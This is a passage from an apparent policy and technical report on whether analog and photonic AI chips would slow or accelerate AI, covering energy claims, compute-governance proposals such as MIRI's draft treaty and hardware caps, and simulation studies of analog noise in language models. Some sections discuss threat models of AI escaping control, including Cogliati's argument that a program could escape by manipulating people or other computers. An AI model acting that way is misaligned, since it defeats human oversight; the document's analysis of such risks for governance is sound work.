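Conventional chip designs may still have room for large energy savings. The first chip from EUCLYD, a Dutch company, ran a complete language model in the laboratory and used 4.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each multiplication and addition, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026). The chip appears to be digital, since IO+ describes programmable processors made with a standard 8-nanometre process. EUCLYD expects the energy to fall below 1 picojoule with a 2-nanometre process. Newer manufacturing would then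 cut the energy used for this step more than fourfold, a larger saving than the whole-system saving in the 70% example.

EUCLYD's claims need the same caution as the analog ones. The 100-fold advantage in the headline is the company's own estimate for a future system. Its planned rack would do about a quintillion low-precision calculations per second on 125 kilowatts. If a multiplication and an addition count as two calculations, the rack would use 0.25 picojoules per pair, a sixteenth of what the first chip used. Lower precision and newer manufacturing might account for the difference, but the company has not yet built the rack.

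### Why saving energy could mean more AI

If analog chips do save energy, developers could use the saving to run more AI rather than cut electricity use. A data centre with a fixed supply of 100 megawatts could do 3.3 times as much computation if it became 3.3 times as efficient. Its electricity use would fall only if customers wanted less computation than that. Unconventional AI clearly expects them to want more, since Krishnamoorthy describes energy as the most important barrier to scaling AI, and the company intends to sell inference from its own machines.

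Chips that only do inference could also speed up training by freeing power for it. Suppose a developer spends 60 of its 100 megawatts on inference and 40 on training. If analog chips cut the energy for inference 3.3-fold, inference would need about 18 megawatts, leaving 82 for training. The developer could then double its training without more power, if it could buy the extra GPUs. More training compute generally allows more capable models, though this example doesn't show how much sooner any particular capability would arrive.

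The effect would be much weaker if electricity weren't the limit. If electricity made up 20% of the cost of running a model, a 3.3-fold energy saving would reduce the total cost by only 14%. And if developers were short of chips, analog hardware would help only if manufacturers could make it in addition to GPUs. Neurophos says that standard chip factories can produce its modulators, which would make expansion easier, but each of its processors would also need 768 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. If that memory were scarce, photonic processors might replace GPUs rather than add to them.

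This is a good reason to think that analog chips would speed AI up if developers could use them alongside digital ones, but it doesn't show that AI would progress faster on analog chips alone. The proposed savings rely on digital memory and control circuits, and usually on digital training, all of which a strict analog-only rule would remove. A looser rule that allowed mixed chips could well backfire, because it would push investment towards hardware that might be more efficient than what it replaced.

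### George Dyson on analog systems and control

The historian of technology George Dyson worries instead that analog systems will escape human control. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) predicts that the next revolution in computing will come from analog systems "over which digital programming no longer has control". He argues that people keep control of digital computing as long as the machines need human programmers. In an analog system, the complexity is in how the parts connect, and there is no code for anyone to write or correct. Brains work this way, and they learn to control their surroundings.

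The title refers to Dyson's proposed law that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. He points out that people could still build such a system, because they can build things they don't understand. He concludes that programmers and their ethical advisers could never guarantee that an AI would be good, however closely they supervised its algorithms.

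Dyson's main examples run on digital computers, not on machines that calculate with voltages or light. One is a traffic map that collects drivers' speeds and locations. Drivers use the map to choose their routes, which changes the traffic and then the map, so the system directs traffic without anyone in a control room. Another is a social network that begins as a record of people's relationships and ends up shaping them. Dyson calls these systems analog because the overall flow of signals matters in them more than any individual bit, and he accepts that there is "no precise distinction" between the two kinds of computing.

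The examples do support a weaker claim, that a system can have effects its programmers didn't write or foresee. But the company that runs a traffic map can still change how it suggests routes, or switch it off. The lack of readable code also isn't special to analog hardware, since programmers can't read a digital neural network's behaviour off its weights either. If Dyson is right that intelligent systems are too complicated to understand, that is as much a problem for digital AI as for analog AI.

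A better argument than Dyson's for thinking that analog hardware would be harder to control is that engineers would find it harder to inspect and test. They can save a digital network exactly, run it again on the same input and test a copy safely elsewhere. They could do none of these things reliably with a noisy analog machine whose quirks nobody has measured. But the difficulty of copying such a machine would also help to contain it, because it couldn't easily copy itself onto other computers.

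## The view that the amount of computation matters, not the kind

A third view is that hardware can slow AI only by limiting how much compute developers have. More compute makes AI more capable, and an idealised analog computer can calculate anything a digital one can. A ban on digital chips would therefore slow AI only if it left developers with less compute, and a direct cap on compute would slow it more reliably.

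*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for the first step. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Compute per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, a factor of roughly 40 to 90 over the same period. Most of the remaining growth, a factor of several million, came from spending more on larger clusters of chips. Researchers have also found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises.

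All of this evidence comes from digital machines. It is good evidence that the amount of compute matters, but it can't rule out that the kind matters too.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could control compute more easily than other inputs to AI, because large amounts of it can be detected, withheld and measured.

Large-scale computing can be detected because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building with a large power supply. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and storage. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and finding one doesn't reveal what its chips are calculating.

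Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nobody has a comparable measure of researchers' talent.

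The supply chain is also highly concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints the circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

Analog chips are physical objects too, so people could be kept from getting them just as easily, but the chips might be harder to detect. If they cut a cluster's energy use to a tenth, the 25-megawatt site would need only 2.5 megawatts. Designs that didn't require the newest factories could also come from many more suppliers.

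### Limiting the compute that companies spend on research

The mildest proposals let companies keep their chips but limit how much they use them to improve AI. The blogger felipecalerof makes one such proposal in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* He estimates that the final training run takes about 10% of a company's research compute, though his figure comes mainly from one company in one year. A cap on that run alone would leave the rest available for finding better algorithms.

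He would therefore cap each company's annual research compute and tax it at a rising rate as the company approached the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would stop companies from putting their whole allowance into one giant model. He doesn't propose a number, because he wants regulators to adjust the cap as they learn more. They could raise it for a company that showed it could handle faster progress safely.

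The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests requiring a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, so that it keeps earning revenue, and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the company would have to publish its safety work. Few companies would fund capabilities advances that their rivals could read about. The group still assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

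*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) roughly estimates the effect with a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Normally, half of all compute in the model goes to research. Cutting that share to 5% would slow progress by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The extra 5% from safety work would bring the share to 10% and the factor to √5, or about 2.2.

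But total compute in the model doubles every six months, so after about 20 months, 5% of it would equal 50% of today's total. A percentage limit would therefore set research compute back once, and only a limit on the number of operations would cap it.

Developing better algorithms may also take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations developers could have made under various compute caps, such as 5,000 trillion operations per second (five H100s). It concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

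### The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who consider superintelligence a threat to human survival, want to stop its development until it can be made safe, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site.

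The thresholds are meant to stop the training of more capable models while letting people keep using existing ones. Compliance is practical to check because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

The limit on chips also makes the ban on large runs harder to break. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so to reach the banned level they would need

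10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years at full speed. At half speed, which is more realistic, it would take four. But they could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week at full speed, so the chip limit wouldn't stop a small group from doing a run that required approval.

The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because better ones would achieve the same capability with less training. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so the thresholds would have to fall too. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist.

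### Halting chip production

Halting production of advanced chips would limit the world's supply of compute, not just one project's. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, considers a 95% cut in GPU production for a few years. So few companies design and make the chips that a handful of executives could make this cut. Its guess is that the cut might gain a few months or a year, or perhaps nothing.

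The effect on the supply of compute would be larger than that. If installed compute would otherwise double every six months, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, it would reach 16 times today's level in two years, an addition of 15 times today's stock. If manufacturers made only 5% of those added chips, the total would be 1.75 times today's stock, a level that would otherwise have been reached in about five months. The supply would be 19 months behind, and the delay would grow for as long as the halt lasted. The delay in AI itself could be much shorter, since developers would still have the existing chips and could keep improving their methods.

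A commenter objected that the plan amounts to asking Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that didn't comply would benefit massively. felipecalerof rejects limits on chip factories because the collateral damage would be overwhelming. Weather forecasters, for example, would lose access to chips along with AI developers.

### Returning to the computers of 1985

The most severe proposal comes from Josh Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* Consumers would use stand-alone machines that run 10 million operations per second, with 512 KiB of memory (a KiB is 1,024 bytes) and one or two floppy disks of 720 KiB each. Memory and two disks together would hold just under 2 MiB. People who needed more for work other than AI research might get a licence for a machine with 1 GiB of memory and a billion operations per second. To enforce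 this, governments would shut down factories that could make chips with features smaller than 10 micrometres, or perhaps 1 micrometre.

Cogliati believes that 64 KiB of storage is "definitely" too little for a general AI that could make itself independent of people, and that 2 MiB is very likely too little. His reasoning, from the earlier post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, is that a program could escape by manipulating people, its physical surroundings or other computers. Manipulating people probably requires fluent language, and manipulating its surroundings requires some ability to simulate them. A computer with too little memory for either should be safe.

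He applies both tests to 64 KiB, or 65,536 bytes. A typical person knows about 20,000 words, but a plain list of just 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, with no definitions or grammar. For the simulation, he takes a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 molecules and describes each with nine numbers of four bytes, once for the start and once for the end:

1,000 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 72,000 bytes.

Neither the list nor the simulation fits.

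The same tests are much less decisive at 2 MiB. Language programs usually represent a word's meaning as a list of at least 100 numbers. At one byte per number, 512 KiB holds about 5,000 words, which Cogliati considers too few for fluency. But 2 MiB holds almost 21,000, so a full vocabulary would fit, with about 95 KiB left for the program itself and all its other knowledge. The simulation could have 29,000 molecules at 2 MiB.

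His confidence in the 2 MiB limit therefore depends on a general AI needing far more than a vocabulary. Experience supports this. SHRDLU, an early language program that needed roughly 512 KiB, knew fewer than 500 words and could discuss only toy blocks. In *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, Cogliati reports that a small modern language model can hold a conversation on a computer with 4 GiB, 2,048 times the limit. But these are only the smallest programs people have written so far, and a much better one might need less.

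Even the 64 KiB limit depends on conditions. The word list would fit if it were compressed by 14%, though it would leave no room for anything else. The tests also don't cover a program that manipulates other computers, which viruses have done for decades without fluent language or simulations. Cogliati accepts that a network of small computers might add up to a dangerous one. He also counts any disk the program can control as memory, and he excludes processors with a language model built into their circuits.

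His estimates for larger machines leave a wide range of uncertainty:

| Computer | Memory | Operations per second | Cogliati's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KiB | 25 thousand | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 | 8 MiB | 160 million | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 4 GiB | 13.5 billion | Unknown, but thousands together are probably dangerous |
| IBM Watson | 16 TiB | 80 trillion | Probably dangerous |
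| Top-ten supercomputer | 1,000 TiB | 60 quadrillion | Almost certainly dangerous |

The last machine is 2.4 trillion times as fast as the first. Other guesses also vary widely. Steve Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), estimates that one high-end gaming GPU could probably run a human-level AI, though his estimate doesn't cover training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has suggested that a home computer from 1995 might be enough. With so little agreement, only an extremely low cap could offer near certainty, and it would rule out most modern computing.

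Cogliati has since argued that a hardware cap set at the wrong level could make things worse. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, he reasons that an ethical AI probably needs more hardware than an unethical one, since it has to work out whom its actions would harm. A cap between the two levels would allow only the unethical kind. A commenter replied that an AI built without knowing how to make it ethical would almost never turn out ethical, even with the extra hardware. Cogliati's argument also applies only if someone builds such an AI, and he accepts that a lower cap makes that less likely.

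### What a cap would have to count

If the amount of compute is what matters, a cap must count analog operations. Otherwise, developers could avoid the cap by moving their multiplications to analog chips. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations in BERT. If analog chips did that share of a 10²⁴-FLOP training run, an inspector who counted only digital operations would record 2 × 10²¹, and a run of that size wouldn't need approval under MIRI's draft.

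A limit on storage has the same problem. Mythic's M1076 chip holds 80 million weights in its analog cells. At one byte each, these would take up 38 times Cogliati's 2 MiB, even if the computer around the chip has very little ordinary memory.

A rule that allowed only analog chips but didn't limit their number would let developers keep adding compute. If analog chips did less useful work per dollar than digital ones but improved as quickly, the rule would cause only a one-time setback. If they were cheaper for the same work, the rule wouldn't hold developers back at all.

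Counting analog operations fairly would be difficult, because a noisy multiplication may be less useful than an exact one. Counts can also be hard to compare for reasons other than noise. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a gaming GPU reaches its top speed of 10¹⁴ or more operations per second only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's operations are highly sparse, with most connections idle at any moment. A regulator could try to correct for these differences with a conversion rate.

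### Equal compute, unequal sharing

The best objection to this view follows from Hinton's argument about pooling, and a conversion rate wouldn't answer it. Suppose that 1,000 machines each perform 10²¹ operations of training, for a total of 10²⁴. Digital machines can pool their updates to train one network with all 10²⁴ operations, while mortal analog machines produce 1,000 networks trained with 10²¹ operations each, which then have to teach one another. The scaling laws suggest that the single network would be much more capable, although both groups used the same amount of compute.

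Cogliati made a similar point about brains in a LessWrong comment, writing as jrincayc. A signal can travel through a kilometre of optical fibre in less time than a nerve impulse takes to cross one brain. He thinks 50 brains connected by links that fast could probably out-think many more than 50 separate people. This is only a thought experiment, but it implies that the connections themselves can add intelligence.

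Someone who thinks the amount matters could reply that mortal hardware merely limits how much compute goes into a single network, which regulators could also do on digital hardware. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on the connections between chips as one way to enforce a compute cap, because chips that exchange data slowly are hard to combine for a large training run. But unlike mortal hardware, slow connections wouldn't stop anyone from copying a finished network to more digital machines.

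## Can analog hardware run large models?

If analog chips were too inaccurate or too small to run large models, a rule that allowed only analog hardware would limit how far AI could advance. Researchers have mostly tested real analog chips on small networks, so the evidence on large language models comes mainly from simulations, in which a digital computer adds the errors that an analog chip would make. Those errors can ruin a model trained on digital hardware, but researchers have found several ways to recover most of the lost accuracy.

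### Where the errors come from

The first error arises when the chip writes a weight. It sets a cell's conductance by repeatedly adjusting and checking it, but it never hits the target exactly. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a formula for the remaining error, based on measurements of a 64-core chip made of phase-change memory. A weight W has a typical error (standard deviation) of

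σ = c₀M + c₁|W| + c₂W²/M + c₃|W|³/M²,

where M is the largest weight in the same column and c₀ to c₃ are measured constants. For a weight half as large as M, this works out at 5% of M, or 10% of the weight's own value. For a weight a tenth as large as M, it is 3% of M, or 30% of the weight's own value. A single unusually large weight therefore makes the small weights in its column much less accurate.

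The stored weight then drifts. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analog Foundation Models* that the conductance of phase-change memory falls over time and also shifts with temperature. Cells fade by different proportions, so the chip can't fully correct the drift by multiplying its outputs by a single factor. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated five days of drift in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that normally gets 76% of images right. Its accuracy fell to 7% with an older correction method, calibrated once just after the weights were written.

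Reading adds noise of its own. Devices and circuits fluctuate, so reading the same cell twice gives slightly different currents.

The last source of error is conversion between digital and analog signals. A 4-bit analog-to-digital converter (ADC) has only 16 levels, and engineers must choose the range those levels cover. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the levels can be about 0.13 apart. If one output reaches 8, the engineers can either widen the range, which puts the levels about 1 apart and rounds many small outputs to zero, or keep the narrow range and cut the large output down to 1. Many designs use one range for a whole array, because separate ranges for each column need a lot of extra circuitry.

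Calibration can correct errors that stay the same, such as a converter that always reads slightly high. It can't correct random ones.

### Why precision is expensive

Engineers could reduce these errors with better circuits, but Büchel and colleagues note that the power and area needed grow exponentially with precision. Part of the reason is heat. Thermal motion makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate, with a variance of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance. A smooth wave that swings across a range of V volts has a mean square of V²/8, so its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is CV²/8kT. Charging the capacitor once per cycle from a supply of V volts takes an energy of CV². The minimum energy per cycle is therefore

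E = CV² = 8kT × SNR.

Circuit designers associate this limit with the Swiss engineer Eric Vittoz. A signal with b bits of precision needs an SNR of about 1.5 × 4ᵇ, so each extra bit multiplies the minimum energy by four. At room temperature, in femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule):

| Precision | Minimum energy per cycle |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.013 femtojoules |
| 8 bits | 3.3 femtojoules |
| 12 bits | 830 femtojoules |
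| 16 bits | 213,000 femtojoules |

Real circuits use far more than this minimum, but how fast the minimum grows with precision matters more than its exact value. Going from 8 to 16 bits raises the analog minimum 65,536-fold, while a digital multiplier needs only about four times as many parts.

Averaging several cells for each weight runs into the same problem. If the cells' errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of cells, so it takes four times as many cells to halve the error and gain one bit of precision. Analog hardware is therefore attractive only for work that tolerates low precision.

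### Why neural networks tolerate errors

Neural networks tolerate imprecise hardware unusually well, partly because each output is a sum of many products. If a column adds 100 equal products, each off by 10% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is typically off by only 1%. The benefit is smaller when positive and negative products also cancel, but the errors still don't compound as they would in a long chain of multiplications.

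A language model's choice of token also depends on which token has the highest probability, not on the exact probabilities. Slight noise can change that choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied.

Developers of digital models already rely on this tolerance when they store weights in 4 bits to save memory. But a network that tolerates rounding doesn't necessarily tolerate noise. Rounding changes a given weight the same way every time, and Büchel and colleagues found that networks trained to cope with rounding had learned to handle those particular errors, not random ones.

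### Training a network to expect noise

Hardware-aware training adds simulated chip errors while a network trains, so that it learns weights that still work when slightly wrong. In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) used this method to retrain many networks to match their normal digital accuracy in simulation. The networks included image recognisers and transformers, the type of network used for language models.

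Large language models are harder to retrain, because their training data is often unavailable and repeating the training would cost too much. Büchel and colleagues avoided both problems by generating text with the original model and training a noisy copy to imitate the original's outputs on that text, a technique called distillation. In each forward pass, they added a random error to every weight, typically 2–3% of the largest weight in its column, but they used the clean weights in the backward pass. Results improved as the text grew from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, then levelled off. Twenty billion tokens is less than 1% of the text used to train the original models.

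They tested the method on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, and on the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which has about 1 billion. With realistic simulated noise, the retrained models lost about as much accuracy as digital models do with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. In a comparison by Karfakis and Gupta, retraining raised Phi-3-mini's average score under noise from 72.9% to 79.7%, and the Llama model's from 36.4% to 45.5%.

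It takes less computation to leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) used an adapter on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Noise had cut the model's score on reasoning problems to 38%. The adapter raised it to 71%, still about 15 points below the digital model. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026), the adapter's weights are also on noisy analog devices, so training has to handle errors in the forward and backward passes and in the weight updates.

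### Rearranging the weights instead

Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the accuracy without any training. A few large values cause much of the error, because they set the scale for everything else in the array. Their method therefore mixes the weights before writing them, so that no single value stands out. For example, this turns the list 8, 0, 0, 0 into four numbers of size 4, which halves the peak and any errors that scale with it. After the multiplication, a digital circuit reverses the mixing. With perfect hardware, the answer would be exactly the same as without the mixing.

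The largest model they tried was Phi-4, also from Microsoft, with 14 billion weights. They simulated resistive memory one day after the weights were written, with 6-bit ADCs, and averaged the model's scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Phi-4 scored 74.4% in normal digital operation and 27.0% on the simulated analog hardware, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Rearranging the weights raised its score to 72.2%. The extra digital work was less than 1% of the model's operations.

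Larger models recovered more of their digital performance. With 6-bit or 8-bit ADCs, Phi-4 and a Qwen model with 8 billion weights came within 4 points of their digital scores, while models with 1 to 2 billion weights had larger gaps. If that pattern continues, noise will be less of a problem for the most capable models than for the small ones that researchers usually test. But two or three model families are too few to establish a trend.

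### Keeping the sensitive parts digital

Some parts of a model are more sensitive to analog noise than others. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Other parts, such as attention, process every token, so errors there affect every token. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* simulated two such models, DeepSeekMoE with 16 billion weights and OLMoE with 7 billion, on eight tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. In OLMoE, running attention in analog reduced accuracy more than running most of the experts in analog, even though attention holds only 4% of the weights and those experts hold over 80%.

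OLMoE averaged 63.2% on digital hardware. The table shows its scores with errors from writing the weights at the level measured on the 64-core chip and at higher levels.

| Parts kept digital | Share of weights kept digital | Measured noise | 1.5 times the noise | 2.5 times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.1% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| Attention and output layer | 5% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 56.7% |
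| The same, plus a quarter of the experts | 29% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 59.6% |

At the measured noise level, even the all-analog version lost only about 2 points. Keeping parts of the model digital matters more on noisier chips, but it gives up much of the energy saving. By the study's estimates, an all-analog OLMoE would produce about 2,300 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an all-digital one, but only 12 times as many if 5% of the weights were kept digital.

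According to the same study, earlier work on analog language models used models with 1 to 3 billion weights, so DeepSeekMoE is a clear step up. The largest model in any of these simulations is a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, though that test covered noise in attention, not in all of the model's weights. The leading digital models have up to trillions of weights.

### A test on 16 chips

Tests on real hardware lag far behind the simulations. When Büchel and colleagues wrote, researchers had confirmed the benefits of hardware-aware training on analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) went further in *Beyond Autoregression*, using a system of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory. The analog chips multiplied by the fixed weights and digital hardware did everything else, so the researchers warn that their measurements don't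 show a complete model running on the chips.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right and can't change a token once it's written. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, leaving the uncertain ones until it has more context. Researchers tested both kinds on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with noise of about 15% of each weight's size. The score of Llama 3, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The score of LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%.

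The reason seems to be that when noise changes an early token in an ordinary model, every later token follows from the wrong text. Feng, Ye and colleagues made a smaller diffusion model finalize a token either in the first round or eight rounds later. Waiting reduced later disagreement with the correct text from about 84% to 27%. Using 512 rounds instead of 256 also helped. LLaDA's score then fell only from 74.1% to 71.2%, though each answer took twice as long.

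Llama's large loss on maths problems suggests that multiple-choice tests, which most of the simulations used, understate the damage. If noise ruined the answer at one token in a thousand, a 100-token answer would escape error 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning almost never would. That calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes the model can't notice and correct a mistake. On a set of harder maths problems, Büchel and colleagues' retrained models gained at least as much from extra computation per answer as comparable low-precision digital models. But none of these studies tested the very long chains of reasoning that the best current models produce.

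Feng, Ye and colleagues also estimated how much noise could be added to each model before its results became 2% worse. For Llama 3, the limit was 3% of each weight's size, a fifth of the noise in the test. Averaging 25 cells per weight would reduce the noise to that level. LLaDA's limit was 9%, which would take about three cells per weight. These limits are provisional, and retraining Llama to tolerate noise would probably raise its limit, but they show how much the hardware requirements can depend on the model.

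### Attention and its changing numbers

Arrays that hold fixed weights are poorly suited to storing attention's temporary data. For each token, the model has to store a key, a list of numbers used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, a list containing the information to pass on. Writing these to phase-change or resistive memory at every step is slow, uses a lot of energy and wears out the cells. Büchel and colleagues, Karfakis and Gupta, and Feng, Ye and colleagues therefore all left this part of attention to digital circuits.

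In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) attempt to compute attention in analog using the gain-cell design mentioned earlier. Each number is stored as charge on a tiny capacitor, which takes about 10 nanoseconds to write. One array multiplies the new token's query, a list of numbers used to score the relevance of each stored token, by the stored keys. It sends the results as pulses of varying length to a second array, which multiplies them by the stored values. Using pulses avoids a power-hungry analog-to-digital converter (ADC) between the two arrays. The arrays hold the keys and values for the last 1,024 tokens, and each new token overwrites the oldest.

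The circuit computes a simplified version of ordinary attention. It replaces softmax, the function that turns relevance scores into shares adding up to 100%, with a simpler one that sets negative scores to zero. Keys and values have only 3 bits each. Copying GPT-2's weights straight into this design produced nonsense, so Leroux and colleagues retrained the model under most of the circuit's restrictions, then rescaled each layer to fit the cells' uneven response. After both steps, the model performed about as well as GPT-2, but only in simulation.

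The charge also leaks away, with a time constant of 5 milliseconds in the standard silicon version. A model that writes 100 tokens per second needs about 10 seconds to fill the 1,024-token window, so the cells would lose their contents long before the window filled unless the chip kept refreshing them. The full design assumes cells made with oxide transistors, which can hold their charge for up to several seconds.

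Another approach keeps only the most important tokens digital. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that noise does most harm in the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The recent tokens hold the immediate context. The first ones matter because softmax has to distribute 100% of the attention even when nothing is relevant, and models learn to put the surplus on the first token. Damage to that token therefore affects all the later ones.

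Their design stores the first 8 tokens and the 120 most recent ones digitally and keeps the rest in analog memory. They measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. They based their noise model on measurements of hundreds of chips, but ran the language models only in simulation.

| Model | Digital | All tokens in analog memory | 128 tokens kept digital |
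|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 12.35 | 80.98 | 14.92 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 6.87 | 11.20 | 7.38 |
| Average of nine models | 11.06 | 33.91 | 11.95 |

The tests used texts of about 8,000 tokens, so the design protected less than 2% of the tokens in each. Attention is an obstacle to purely analog chips, but a small amount of digital memory removes most of the difficulty.

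### Fitting a trillion weights

An analog chip that keeps its weights in place needs a cell for every weight, even for those it rarely uses. IBM's 64-core research chip holds about 4.2 million weights and Mythic's M1076 about 80 million. At those densities, and ignoring attention's temporary values, a model would need the following number of chips:

| Weights in the model | IBM research chip | Mythic M1076 |
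|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,900 | 100 |
| 32 billion | 7,600 | 400 |
| 1 trillion | 238,000 | 12,500 |

By comparison, a trillion 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes of digital memory, less than the 768 gigabytes that Neurophos plans to attach to a single processor. The contrast is sharper for mixture-of-experts models, because a digital system can leave unused experts in cheap memory, while most of an analog system's computing cells would be idle for any given token.

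The IBM chip wasn't designed for maximum capacity. A company that can buy 20,000 GPUs could also buy 12,500 smaller chips. Memory makers already stack storage cells in many layers, and Büchel and colleagues argue that analog chips with stacked cells could hold trillion-weight models in a small space. Fitting such a model on 1,000 chips would require each to hold a billion weights, 12.5 times as many as Mythic's chip holds. Loading the model in pieces would take fewer chips, but the weights would have to move again.

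Limited capacity is therefore a serious problem today, and it would probably delay anyone who had to switch to analog hardware quickly. The limit isn't permanent, because manufacturers can make denser chips or more of them.

### Is there a ceiling in principle?

In the 1990s, a theoretical result seemed to suggest that analog computers could do more than digital ones. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that idealised networks could solve problems no digital computer can, if the networks fed their outputs back in as inputs and their weights were exact real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a single weight could contain the answers to an endless list of yes-or-no questions, one per digit.

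No physical machine could read them. By the thermal limit above, a signal precise to 100 bits would need at least 8 × 10⁴⁰ joules per cycle, more than the Sun gives off in six million years. Ulmann and colleagues explain that the extra computing power disappears once the machine has to work despite small disturbances, which leaves the equivalence between idealised analog and digital computers described earlier.

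In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that any fixed amount of noise, however small, reduces an analog network to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of distinguishable states. This limit is less severe than it sounds, because every real digital computer also has limited memory and is therefore a finite automaton. The result seems to conflict with the equivalence between analog networks and digital computers because it fixes the noise and the size of the network, while the equivalence allows precision to increase as the problem requires. In practice, engineers can add states by adding cells. A thousand cells with 4 reliable bits each can store 4,000 bits.

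Noise also needn't build up without limit, because a circuit can restore its signals to one of two clean levels after each step, as digital chips do. Engineers could therefore build a digital computer out of analog parts, unless a rule forbade restoring signals to discrete levels. The mixed chips in these experiments already rely on something similar, because their ADCs turn each layer's outputs into bits that pick up no more noise until the next analog multiplication.

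## Can analog hardware train large models?

Nobody has yet trained a large model on analog hardware. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024), a review that *Nature* published in 2025, concluded that no analog training method had matched the scale and performance of backpropagation. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) lists representative attempts to train whole networks in analog memory arrays. Of these, the largest on physical hardware, from 2018, had about 205,000 weights, and the largest in simulation, the paper's own, had about 124 million.

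### Why training is harder than inference

During inference the weights stay fixed, so engineers can measure a chip's errors and tune the network around them. During training the weights keep changing, and an error in one update affects every later calculation.

Training also involves work that inference doesn't. The change to a weight is

ΔWᵢⱼ = η × xᵢ × δⱼ,

where xᵢ is the layer's input i and δⱼ is the error for output j, positive if the output should be higher. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the steps. This is called the outer-product update, because it multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. With a learning rate of 0.01, the changes for a layer with two inputs and two outputs might be:

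| | Output 1, error 0.2 | Output 2, error −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, value 1.0 | +0.002 | −0.004 |
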